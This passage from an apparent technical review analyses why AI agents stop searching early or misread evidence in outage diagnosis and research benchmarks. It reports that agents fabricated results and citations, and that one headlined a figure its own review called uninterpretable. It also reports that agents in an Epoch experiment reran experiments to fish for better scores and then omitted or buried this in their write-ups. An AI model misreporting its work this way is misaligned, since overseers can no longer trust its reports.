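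Roig also reports a larger comparison for DeepSeek on a database task with six questions. Average success over eight sets of 30 runs rose from 52.9% to 87.5% when the prompt included a hint to examine the structure first. The hint also told the agent to answer 0 if the requested company was absent. Without the hint, the agent sometimes substituted a company with a similar name, so the instruction to examine the structure explains only part of the gain.

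AgentGym2 prompted every agent to verify its final answer, read all README files and avoid trusting its own knowledge too much, but the agents still explored too little. Roig's instruction was more specific, because it named which tool to use and when. That may be why it worked better, though neither study compared general and specific instructions on the same tasks.

### Giving up on a source after an error

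A query can return nothing because there is nothing to find, or because it used the wrong name, covered the wrong period or reached a broken tool. An agent that doesn't distinguish these cases may abandon a source that holds the answer. Lu and colleagues call this a "friction stop". They found it in 12.5% of Qwen's wrong runs in ThinkDepth.ai and none of Sonnet's. On the RCA100 benchmark, friction stops occurred in 15.1% of unmodified runs with two models in six frameworks.

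This cause is fairly clear in the trajectory, where the agent's last query to the missing source returned an error or an empty result and the agent never corrected it. An investigator can run a corrected version of the query. If it returns the decisive evidence, the agent gave up too soon. If it also returns nothing, the tool or the data may be at fault. An agent that goes on to cite the empty result as proof that a component is healthy has also misread the data.

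Granite sometimes stopped searching even after a successful query. In 4 of its 11 failures on a database task with irrelevant tables, it retrieved the full database structure but concluded that a table it needed was missing. It then recorded no result, even though the necessary data were in other tables.

### Searches that the framework ends

The agent doesn't always choose when to stop. Lu and colleagues describe several frameworks whose design restricts the search:

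- OpenRCA's framework accepts a diagnosis as soon as the agent can give one.
- GoS, which tests hypotheses about the fault, fixes them at the start. It allows only three retrieval steps, so it tests only the most credible hypothesis.
- OpsAgent provides a set of features extracted from the telemetry in advance, and the model can't make any queries of its own.

In the last case, it makes no sense to ask why the model didn't examine a missing source, because the framework never offered it. For example, some fixed procedures omit logs altogether.

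An agent may stop early because it used too many of its allowed steps on preliminary work. Roig's framework allowed 20 rounds, with one tool call in each. A model that used several rounds to guess table names had fewer left for the question, and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes ran out while still working out the structure of the files.

Limits on prompt length have a similar effect. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the model Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because the accumulated search results no longer fitted in the prompt. Many of those runs had already retrieved a sufficient document. Tongyi DeepResearch's framework also rejected about one in nine searches because the model wrote queries as lists and the search tool accepted only single strings. Those searches appear in the trajectory but never reached the search engine, so an investigator should check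 what a tool executed before blaming the model's choice of queries.

An investigator can test whether the stopping rule matters by refusing the agent's first answer and letting it continue. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a program that did this for an agent that tended to write its report after one shallow pass. In one case, the agent tried to stop with a candidate whose score was no better than the baseline after accounting for random variation. The program blocked the stop, and the search continued. In another run, the agent still chose the baseline after the extra work. Refusing an answer can therefore show that an agent was able to keep working, but not that more work would have helped.

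### What training teaches an agent about stopping

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. If only a correct final answer earns a reward, an extra search carries no penalty and might help. *LightSearcher* (2025) reports that this leads models to search too much, and that developers have responded by adding penalties for using tools.

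Penalties can push the model too far the other way. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, criticise a reward that falls by a fixed fraction *f* if the agent used any tool. Leaving aside a small term for correct formatting, a correct answer then earns 1 without searching and 1 − *f* with it. If *d* is the chance of being right without searching and *s* the chance with it, searching earns more on average only when

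(1 − *f*) × *s* > *d*

With a 10% penalty for searching, a model that is right 70% of the time without searching and 75% of the time with searching earns 0.70 by answering directly and 0.675 by searching. Training then favours the less accurate choice. But if the model cannot answer correctly without searching, searching still earns more, so the penalty alone shouldn't teach it to skip searches that are clearly necessary. This particular penalty is the same for one search as for ten, so it discourages the first search more than later ones.

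Yan and colleagues instead reward the agent for correctly choosing whether to search. They let the model attempt each training question eight times without tools and label the question as needing a search only if all eight fail, so one lucky success is enough to label it as not needing one. With their reward weights, the agent earns more by answering such a question directly unless searching raises accuracy by more than about 29 percentage points.

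Other rewards set a target for the number of searches. *LightSearcher* records the fewest tool calls that have led to a correct answer on a question and reduces the reward when the agent uses more. *SAAS* (2026) similarly penalises searches beyond the minimum among the correct attempts in a training group, though it adds no penalty when it's unclear whether a question needs a search. In both methods, the shortest correct run may have been a lucky guess. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, nearly half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses rested on incomplete evidence. If a run like that sets the minimum, other runs can be penalised for making the checks it skipped.

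Some developers reward longer searches. *LexiHorizon* (2026) increases the reward for a correct answer by 0.5% per tool call, up to 15% at 30 calls, and gives wrong answers no bonus. *SearchArt* (2026) penalises only very short and very long runs. Both methods base rewards on the amount of searching, which Liu and colleagues found to be only weakly related to answer accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists rewards based on evidence. One checks whether the text the agent extracted from its results contains the correct answer, which is more relevant to investigating incomplete exploration.

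The same training can produce an agent that sometimes stops too early and sometimes searches for too long. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent trained with reinforcement learning. In one run, the agent stopped after 13 queries without an answer, apparently because the reasoning had become too complex. In another, it found the correct answer at step 7 and then made more than ten further searches. Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, never answered a question on which KARL had settled for a likely answer, because it kept trying to verify every condition until it had used all 200 steps.

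These papers explain how a reward could make an agent stop early, but they don't show that rewards caused the early stops in commercial models, whose developers rarely publish their rewards. The closest comparison in Roig's study is between DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, which share an architecture but were trained differently after the initial stage. V3 scored 59.4% on the full benchmark and V3.1 scored 92.2%, an improvement Roig attributes to reinforcement learning that taught V3.1 to check its work. However, he analysed only V3.1's trajectories, so the comparison doesn't directly show that V3 checked less.

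### Confidence and the price of another query

Every query costs time and money, so a sensible agent must stop somewhere. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) names the ability to judge when a search is complete as perhaps the most critical one for research agents to develop. The basic rule is to continue while the expected gain from another query exceeds its price:

*V* × (*p*′ − *p*) > *c*

Here *V* is the value of a correct answer, *p* is the agent's current chance of being right, *p*′ is its expected chance after seeing the query's result, and *c* is the penalty for making the query.

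Suppose a correct diagnosis earns 100 points and each query deducts 5. An agent has found an anomaly on server A, but the cause could also be the disk on server B. The evidence so far gives a 60% probability that A is the cause, and a query about B's disk would settle the question. Answering now earns 60 points on average. Querying first earns 100 − 5 = 95, so the agent should query first.

Now suppose that the agent wrongly believes the probability to be 97%:

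| Probability that A is the cause | Expected value of answering now | Expected value of querying first |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, from the evidence | 60 | 95 |
| 97%, as the agent believes | 97 | 95 |

The agent applies the rule correctly and stops. Because it is overconfident, it estimates that it will score 97 points but will average 60, which is 35 fewer than if it made the query. Under this scoring, it should answer immediately only when its answer has at least a 95% chance of being right.

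In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) derive the same kind of threshold for a game in which one of several boxes contains a prize. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by γ, and the best policy is to choose a box once the probability that it holds the prize exceeds γ. Qwen3-8B, a small model, could follow this policy when given the probabilities. Real tasks are harder because the agent has to estimate them itself.

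Models can be very bad at judging whether they can answer a question without searching. Ding and colleagues asked a model how confident it was of answering factual questions without looking anything up. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used questions with known answers to measure how often the model was right at each level of stated confidence. Replacing its stated confidence with the measured accuracy for that level reduced the error to 0.029.

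This correction may not hold for confidence after a long investigation, because the figure comes from questions the model had not yet researched. A low calibration error also doesn't mean that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 40% of the time and always claims to be 95% sure, the correction turns every 95% into 40%, which makes the average accurate but doesn't help the agent tell which answers need another query. In CAVEAT, agents often stated that they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so such a statement is weak evidence that a search is complete.

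An agent also has to estimate whether its next query will find anything. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, models answered correctly 71.6 percentage points more often when they had retrieved a sufficient document. If the document accounted for that whole difference, a search with a 5-point penalty would be worthwhile only when its chance of finding such a document exceeded about 7%. Repeating a failed query has a lower chance than that, but a promising new query may have a much higher one. The rule as written also counts only the next query's immediate benefit, so it can undervalue a query that helps only when combined with a later one.

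In outage diagnosis, another query usually takes much less money and time than a wrong answer wastes. In the runs that Kim and colleagues studied, each step cost roughly 7.5 cents and took about two minutes. If a correct diagnosis is worth $100, a step covers its computing cost if it raises the chance of success by about 0.075 percentage points. The two minutes matter more while a service is down, but a wrong diagnosis can keep engineers working on the wrong component for much longer.

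## Checking whether a stronger model removes the failures

Replacing the model is often the easiest change a team can make to an agent. To test whether a stronger model removes misreading and incomplete exploration, the team runs the current and stronger models on the same cases in the same framework and counts each failure across all runs.

Counting only the wrong runs can mislead. A stronger model has fewer of them, so an error can become rarer overall and still appear in a larger share of the wrong runs that remain. The overall rate of a failure is

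P(failure) = P(wrong) × P(failure | wrong) + P(right) × P(failure | right)

where P(failure | wrong) is the share of wrong runs that contain it. A comparison based on that share alone ignores how many wrong runs each model had, as well as everything that happened in the right ones.

### Two models in the same framework

Lu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus in ThinkDepth.ai on the same 500 RCABench incidents. Sonnet named a true root cause in 90.0% of them and Qwen in 79.2%, leaving 50 wrong runs for Sonnet and 104 for Qwen. The table gives the number and share of these wrong runs that contained each failure.

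| Failure | Sonnet, share of wrong runs | Qwen, share of wrong runs | Sonnet, runs | Qwen, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading: caller and callee confused | 86.0% | 61.5% | 43 | 64 |
| Misreading: loudest anomaly trusted | 42.0% | 32.7% | 21 | 34 |
| Misreading: silence taken for health | 30.0% | 44.2% | 15 | 46 |
| Omission: link between services untested | 54.0% | 68.3% | 27 | 71 |
| Omission: resources unchecked | 34.0% | 63.5% | 17 | 66 |
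| Omission: no healthy baseline | 26.0% | 51.9% | 13 | 54 |
| Omission: no finer level of detail | 18.0% | 16.3% | 9 | 17 |
| Omission: timing unchecked | 4.0% | 8.7% | 2 | 9 |
| Omission: similar components not compared | 2.0% | 25.0% | 1 | 26 |
| Cause outside the permitted list | 82.0% | 20.2% | 41 | 21 |

Over all 500 incidents, Sonnet gave a wrong diagnosis that confused the caller with the callee 43 times, compared with 64 for Qwen. However, the error appeared in a larger share of Sonnet's wrong runs than of Qwen's.

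The six omission codes fall from 243 in Qwen's wrong runs to 69 in Sonnet's, a drop of 72%. The three misreading codes fall from 144 to 79, a drop of 45%. Because omissions fall more, misreading makes up 53% of the combined total for Sonnet, compared with 37% for Qwen. Lu and colleagues are describing these shares, not the number of errors, when they write that Qwen fails mainly by omission and Sonnet by misreading.

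If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the falls in untested links and unchecked resources are far too large to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for caller-callee confusion and for trusting the loudest anomaly, where differences this large would arise by chance with probabilities of about 0.03 and 0.07 respectively.

One error was more common with Sonnet, which returned a cause outside the permitted list in 41 wrong runs, compared with 21 for Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Sonnet is better at forming new hypotheses from the evidence but sometimes makes one up.

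They coded only the wrong runs, so the table omits any errors in Sonnet's 450 right runs and Qwen's 396. If both models confused caller and callee at the same rate in their right runs, Sonnet's total for this error would stay lower unless that rate exceeded 39%. That is unlikely, because the error appeared in only 11.8% of all unmodified runs on the RCA100 benchmark. But if only Sonnet made the error in its right runs, a rate of about 5% would make the totals equal.

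Omissions in right runs are a bigger concern, because Sonnet's right runs were shorter and it may have reached some answers by skipping checks. Across all runs, right and wrong, about 86 of Sonnet's and 417 of Qwen's contained no query about the resources of a named component. Many incidents didn't need such a query, but coding only the wrong runs can't explain a gap this large between the models.

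If failing to check resources causes wrong answers, Sonnet's lead over Qwen should be largest on faults that show up in resource metrics. Sonnet solved 94% of resource faults, against Qwen's 75%, and 93% of faults in Java code, against 66%. The gap was smaller on network faults, at 89% to 82%, and Qwen was slightly ahead on faults in web requests, at 88% to 87%.

Sonnet's advantage was also larger when the fault lay further from the service that raised the alarm. With two links between them, Sonnet solved 88.2% of incidents and Qwen 85.5%. With four links, Sonnet solved 96.8% and Qwen 66.0%. These percentages imply 94 incidents with four links, of which Sonnet solved 91 and Qwen 62. Those 29 additional incidents make up more than half of Sonnet's overall lead of 54.

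When the diagnosis was correct, Sonnet traced how the fault had spread about as accurately as Qwen did. The links it reported matched the annotated ones with an average Edge F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.66 for Qwen. Sonnet cost $4.64 per incident at list prices and Qwen cost $0.21, so each additional correct diagnosis with Sonnet cost about $41.

This comparison covers only two models, and they come from different developers, so they differ in more than general ability. Kim and colleagues found a different pattern across five models. The more accurate models tended to misread less but did not explore more completely, though the study's yes-or-no label may have hidden an improvement in exploration.

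### Fewer queries and more right answers

*Free to Look, Free to Reason*, by Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compares newer models on RCAtlas, a benchmark drawn from eight public datasets, including OpenRCA and RCA100. The researchers screened 542 of the 2,359 cases and kept 348. They excluded cases with contradictory labels or incomplete data, and 56 in which neither a model nor an automatic check found evidence of the fault. From the 348, they chose 90 cases covering ten classes of fault. The screening makes it harder to blame a wrong answer on missing evidence.

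They ran six models from 2026 in simple frameworks that leave the investigation to the model. In the SQL agent, the model queries the raw telemetry in a single ReAct loop. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it writes and runs its own analysis programs. The table shows first-answer accuracy, the share of cases in which the agent's top answer was a true root cause. It also gives each model's score on a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

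| Model | Capability index | SQL agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.9 | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5 | 71.1% | not run |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.1 | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46.3 | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.8 | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.4 | not run | 86.7% |

Accuracy generally rises with the index, but not smoothly. MiMo scores well below models with similar index values, partly because it left some cases unfinished. Sol and Astra have almost the same accuracy in Codex, even though Astra ran at a higher effort setting.

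Bi and colleagues also measured how the investigation changed when they replaced Luna with Sol, and when they raised Sol's reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model think for longer. "Components queried" is the share of all listed services, pods and machines that the agent's queries covered.

| Change | Agent | Tool actions per case | Components queried | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
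| Luna to Sol | Codex | 7.5 to 6.1 | 16% to 12% | 17.8 points |
| Luna to Sol | SQL agent | 31.4 to 24.9 | 21% to 12% | 14.4 points |
| Sol, more effort | Codex | 6.1 to 8.5 | 12% to 17% | 2.2 points |
| Sol, more effort | SQL agent | 24.9 to 33.8 | 12% to 18% | 2.2 points |

The stronger model, Sol, searched less than Luna and was right more often. It also reached the faulty component sooner. The SQL agent typically first named the component in a query at step 14 with Sol and step 17 with Luna. Codex typically did so at step 3 with Sol and step 5 with Luna.

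Sol's main advantage over Luna, however, was in recognising the root cause once it had queried it. Sol's queries named the root cause in only two to five more cases per hundred than Luna's, so this difference could account for at most 5 of the 14 to 18 points gained in accuracy.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that the stronger model improved most on omissions, because the two studies measure different things. If an agent checks a faulty server's response times but never its disk, it may miss the decisive metric. Lu and colleagues would count that as an omission, while Bi and colleagues would count the root cause as visited because the agent queried the faulty component. The Luna and Sol runs have no labels for misreading, so the better recognition could have come from choosing the right metrics or from interpreting them correctly.

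Raising the effort produced more queries but little extra accuracy. With Luna at its maximum setting, the SQL agent took 53.9 actions per case instead of 31.4 and typically reached the root cause later, at step 22. Across both models and agents, more effort added 2 to 4 points of accuracy and took 1.5 to 4 times as long. A gain of 2.2 points is two more solved cases out of 90, which could easily be chance. If the agents had failed mainly because they ran too few queries, the extra effort should have helped more.

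### Solving the same case every time

An agent can give different answers when it repeats a case. Bi and colleagues ran Luna and Sol three times on all 90 cases and measured how often the results changed. Let *s*ᵢ(*p*) be 1 if the agent solved case *i* on pass *p*, and 0 if it did not. Then

*A* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₚ *s*ᵢ(*p*)

*U* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [maxₚ *s*ᵢ(*p*) − minₚ *s*ᵢ(*p*)]

*A* is the share of cases solved at least once, and *U* is the share solved on some passes but not all. Subtracting *U* from *A* gives the share solved every time.

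The stronger model, Sol, mainly helped by consistently solving cases that Luna solved only sometimes. Replacing Luna with Sol raised *A* by only 2 to 7 points, but *U* fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Luna succeeded on every attempt for about half the cases, while Sol did so for about 80%.

Luna's mistakes were concentrated in certain cases. If it had the same 69% chance of solving every case, about 64% of the cases would have had mixed results over three passes. The actual share was about half that, because Luna solved many cases every time and never solved 14% to 16% of the cases.

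One failed run is weak evidence of what a model can't do. If the model solves the case on another run, it can probably find and interpret the necessary evidence, unless it guessed. If every run fails, missing data or missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation.

The variation also makes single-run comparisons unreliable. Luna's three passes in Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76%. A team that compared one model's good pass with another's bad pass could easily rank the two models in the wrong order. Sol's passes differed by at most 4.5 points.

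Running a cheaper model several times is another option. In Codex, Luna cost about 0.9 cents per case and Sol about 15 cents, so a team could run Luna 16 times for the price of one Sol run. The team would still need a way to recognise the right answer among those runs.

### Invented evidence and shallow searches in research

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. Each task gave the agent the existing knowledge and an unresolved problem. The agent then had to plan a study, search the literature, run code, and write and review a report. Eight models attempted each task once, giving 800 runs that averaged 92 steps.

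A judge agent checked the code, logs, data and report from each run for 45 kinds of failure. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, Cohen's kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.75. For five of these failures, the table shows how many of each model's 100 runs contained that failure.

| Model | Framework | Hallucinated evidence | Invented results | Unvetted data | Shallow search | Stopped early |
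|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 19 | 3 | 18 | 61 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 17 | 3 | 26 | 58 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 13 | 6 | 21 | 45 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 16 | 29 | 22 | 49 | 13 |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Code | 23 | 19 | 29 | 49 | 10 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Code | 25 | 36 | 23 | 57 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 37 | 23 | 16 | 71 | 17 |
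| GPT-5 mini | Codex | 61 | 6 | 24 | 49 | 44 |

The number of runs with hallucinated evidence, such as a citation to a source that doesn't exist, ranges from 13 to 61 across the eight models. But the two highest counts come from the two models that ran outside Claude Code, so the framework may have contributed. The other six counts range from 13 to 25, and chance alone would produce a spread that wide about a quarter of the time.

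The models differ much more clearly in how often they invent results than in how often they use unvetted data. Among the models run in Claude Code, the count of invented results ranges from 3 for each of the two Claude models to 36 for Qwen3.7-Max, far more than chance would explain. The use of unvetted data varies little across all eight models, and the differences are consistent with chance.

The Claude models seldom stopped early, yet they had the two highest counts of shallow search within Claude Code. That difference may be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that models that seldom stop early cover more of the relevant literature.

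The closest category to misreading is a conclusion that the method doesn't support, since citing a nonexistent source or fabricating a result is invention. The judge found unsupported conclusions in 72 to 81 of each model's 100 runs. Opus 4.8 had 80 such runs and GPT-5 mini had 73, so the stronger model showed no advantage.

The most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, was finding a serious flaw and then reporting the conclusion unchanged. In one study of energy forecasting, the agent reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent wrote that the neural network was almost certainly broken and that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

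Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest count of ignored flaws, 60, compared with 84 for Opus 4.8. But the judge found superficial reviews in 54 of Gemini's runs and only 18 of Opus's. Better reviewing can raise the count of ignored flaws, because an agent has to find a flaw before it can ignore it.

The labelling method may also have obscured differences between models. An automatic checker set a minimum length and a minimum number of problems for each analysis, with a nominal target of at least 28 problems. If an analysis fell short, the judge had to try again and list at least five more problems. These rules encourage the judge to find faults even in good runs, which would make strong and weak models look more alike.

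Fei and colleagues conclude that the underlying weakness lies in the models, because the same failures recur in all eight combinations of model and framework. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern and concluded that the framework was responsible. Neither inference is secure, and no model in the research study ran in more than one framework.

### Choosing experiments and reporting them

A model can be good at deciding what to test next and still give a misleading account of what it found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a method for further training a language model. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

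Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, so these overstatements were not simply misreadings. The models left this problem out of their conclusions, so a grader who saw only the final report might think the agent had mistaken noise for an improvement. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects deliberate cheating or confusion.

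Newer models still struggled, even though they had probably seen the human method in training. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments with negative results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by building on a partial version of it, without acknowledging the source.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments and found much stronger performance. Its eight tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the program. The model then reads the results and designs the next experiment. At least two human experts did each task with the same coding agent and limit of 40 GPU-hours.

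Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, it would need about 17 GPU-hours to match a result that took an expert 40. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for every competitor hardly changed the ratio.

The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so newer models reach a given result much sooner. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

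Like OpenRCA's controller, the model plans the work and never sees the code. Jaffe and Sherburn found no evidence that dividing the work this way lowered performance compared with a single agent. But the model can read the measurements while an experiment runs, and the full report and output files afterwards, which OpenRCA's controller cannot do.

The two studies are compatible because they test different skills. TasteVal uses a script to score each submission, so a persuasive write-up earns no credit. The final score comes from test data that the model never sees, so a result that was lucky on the visible data may not hold up. An agent that misinterprets one experiment can correct itself when the next score comes back. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick feedback and ease of checking. An agent diagnosing an outage gets no score after each hypothesis, so its mistakes are more likely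 to reach the final answer.

### Evidence on the newest models

The newest models in the failure counts by Lu and colleagues and by Fei and colleagues are Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and developers have since released stronger ones. Both failures persist in some later models. The evidence comes from Zhang and Li's reversed-evidence tests on a group of models that included Claude Opus 5.5, and from Li and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated store.

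*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the organisation's standard for an employee. That result covers the work as a whole, so it doesn't show how often the models misread data or left relevant data unexamined.

A rise in accuracy also cannot replace a count of failures. *AstronautBench* (2026) has agents explore a simulated world over eight episodes, keeping only their knowledge from one episode to the next. After each episode, they answer the same questions and cite evidence from their own records. Correct answers increased overall, but answers supported by the cited evidence increased more slowly, and the agents stopped discovering new rumours early.

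## Separating the framework's share from the model's

When a team changes its model and accuracy rises, the result doesn't show how much changing the framework would have raised it. Kim and colleagues drew a conclusion about the framework, although they tested five models in only one framework. A crossed comparison avoids both problems by running several models in several frameworks on the same cases. It measures the effects of the model and the framework, and shows whether the effect of one depends on the other.

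### Two models in two frameworks

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* allows such a comparison on its 90 outage cases, because two of its models ran in both the OpenRCA agent and Codex. The table gives first-answer accuracy.

| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gain from changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA agent | 32.2% | 63.3% | 31.1 points |
| Codex | 68.9% | 85.6% | 16.7 points |
| Gain from changing the framework | 36.7 points | 22.3 points | |

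The simple sum that exposed the gap in Kim and colleagues' argument needs one more term here. If *y* is now accuracy,

*y*(*m*, *f*) = μ + α(*m*) + β(*f*) + γ(*m*, *f*)

where γ(*m*, *f*) is the interaction, meaning whatever a particular pairing of model and framework adds beyond their separate effects. Averaged over both rows, the stronger model adds 23.9 points. Averaged over both columns, Codex adds 29.5. The interaction is 16.7 − 31.1 = −14.4 points, so the better framework roughly halves the gap between the models.

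A team that tested the two models only in the OpenRCA agent would therefore overestimate how much the stronger one would help in Codex. For a team that starts with Luna in the OpenRCA agent, the gains from changing only the model and only the framework add up to 67.8 points, but changing both gains only 53.4 points.

Some of this interaction is a ceiling effect, because Luna in Codex has only 31 points left to gain. We can allow for that by comparing odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Flash's odds are 3.6 times Luna's in the OpenRCA agent and 2.7 times in Codex, so the gap still narrows, but by less. The interaction is uncertain with only 90 cases. If the runs are treated as independent, an interaction this large would occur by chance about one time in eight, but the two average effects are far too large to be chance.

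Switching from the OpenRCA agent to the SQL agent raises all three models' scores, by 36.3 points for Luna, 36.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 15.6 for Flash.

A framework can reverse the ranking of two models. In RCAgent, a hand-crafted agent with a limit of 30 steps, Luna scored 54.4% and Flash 50.0%. Flash tends to investigate for longer, and it left 19 cases unanswered, compared with 7 for Luna. Of the cases each answered, Flash was right in 63% and Luna in 59%.

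### Hand-crafted investigations against free ones

Bi and colleagues compared five published diagnosis agents with three simple frameworks: Codex, the SQL agent and "one-shot", which gives the model a selection of the evidence in a single prompt and no tools. In the published agents, the program fixes part of the investigation through written procedures, set stages or specialised roles.

To measure how much the program fixes, the researchers sorted every model call into three kinds. A main call is the next turn of the model in charge. A delegated call is one that this model chooses to hand to another role. A prescribed call happens whatever the model decides, such as the summary that the OpenRCA agent requests after each successful piece of code. The prescribed-call ratio is

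ρ = (1/|*M*|) Σₘ (1/|*C*ₘ|) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ is the number of model calls in case *i*, *f*ᵢ is the number of those that the program prescribed, *C*ₘ is the set of cases that model *m* ran, and *M* is the set of models.

| Framework | Prescribed-call ratio | Average first-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0 | 77.2% |
| SQL agent | 0 | 72.8% |
| One-shot | 0 | 65.3% |
| FoA | 0.51 | 53.3% |
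| RCAgent | 0.35 | 49.3% |
| OpenRCA agent | 0.29 | 43.3% |
| DecompRCA | 1.00 | 28.5% |
| mABC | at least 0.10 | 15.6% |

The averages cover Luna, Haiku and Flash, except that Codex did not run with Haiku and mABC did not run with Flash. With each model, every simple framework beat every published agent. The SQL agent and Codex led the best published agent by 14 to 24 points, depending on the model. One-shot's lead with Luna was 5.9 points, which could be due to chance.

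The ratio separates the two groups but does not predict accuracy within the second. FoA prescribes more of its calls than RCAgent or the OpenRCA agent and is more accurate than either. One-shot has a ratio of zero because the model receives the whole task in one call, but fixed rules choose everything the model reads. It still beat every hand-crafted agent on average, so well-selected evidence can make up for the model not choosing what to look at.

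In DecompRCA, the framework's share of the errors can be calculated, because its program narrows each case to at most 15 candidates and the model only ranks them. The true cause is on the list in 57.8% of cases, so no model could score higher than that. Of the 71.5 points DecompRCA loses on average, 42.2 are lost before the model reads anything, and 29.3 are lost when the model ranks a list that contains the answer.

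### The refused calls to the inventory service

One incident shows how a fixed procedure can cause incomplete exploration. A configuration fault in an online shop left the inventory service with no running copies behind it, so calls from the shopping cart failed. The inventory service stopped receiving traffic but produced no errors. The visible symptoms were in the cart, where the error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5% and the log showed refused connections to inventory.

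Bi and colleagues compared how several frameworks, all running Luna, handled the incident. In the SQL agent, Luna counted failing calls by service, which led it to the cart service. It then searched the logs and found 1,291 lines showing that the inventory service had refused connections from the cart. Before naming inventory, it checked that service's own traffic, which had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. In Codex, Luna reached the same answer in seven commands. In One-shot, the evidence included the refusal line, whose count rose from 43 before the fault to 609 during it, and Luna named inventory in all three passes.

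FoA named the cart as the root cause. It follows standard operating procedures, choosing one based on a description of the fault. Here it described the fault only as a "microservice incident", which matched a generic procedure that covers metrics, entry requests and traces but not logs. After four controller calls, the framework's built-in judge accepted the cart diagnosis.

The agent mABC also stopped at the cart, but for a different reason. It starts from an alert and follows the chain of calls downstream, inspecting the calls that each service receives, so it has nothing to inspect at a service that no longer receives any.

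The model and the incident were the same each time, so the framework determined whether Luna read the decisive log line. This is better evidence that a framework caused incomplete exploration than a high failure rate in a single framework would be. But it is only one incident, and an unusual one for FoA, which was the most accurate method on the twelve cases from the same dataset, RCA-100, at 72.2% compared with 66.7% for Codex. With Luna, FoA used the generic procedure in ten of those twelve cases, so skipping the logs was often harmless.

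The test conditions also put FoA at a disadvantage. FoA was designed for alerts that state the type of fault, which helps it choose a procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have revealed part of the answer. They also had to rebuild FoA from its published description because its code is not available. Even so, the choice of procedure depended partly on the model. Luna ended up with the generic procedure in 69 of the 90 cases, while Flash, which guessed a fault type more often, did so in 33.

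### Nine frameworks on one model

Lu and colleagues found a similar spread when they ran Qwen 3.5 Plus in nine frameworks on the same 500 RCABench incidents.

| Framework | Built for diagnosis | Accuracy | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | no | 79.6% | 1.51 million |
| ThinkDepth.ai | no | 79.2% | 1.74 million |
| AIQ | no | 77.6% | 1.52 million |
| TaskWeaver | no | 65.2% | 0.67 million |
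| RCLAgent V2 | yes | 53.4% | 0.77 million |
| GoS | yes | 48.2% | 0.09 million |
| OpenRCA agent | yes | 46.6% | 0.36 million |
| OpsAgent | yes | 45.8% | 0.08 million |
| mABC | yes | 42.6% | 0.16 million |

All four general-purpose frameworks beat all five built for root cause analysis. TaskWeaver, the weakest of the four, is the only one of them that follows a fixed plan. RCLAgent V2 starts a sub-agent for each span of a trace and checks each span in isolation.

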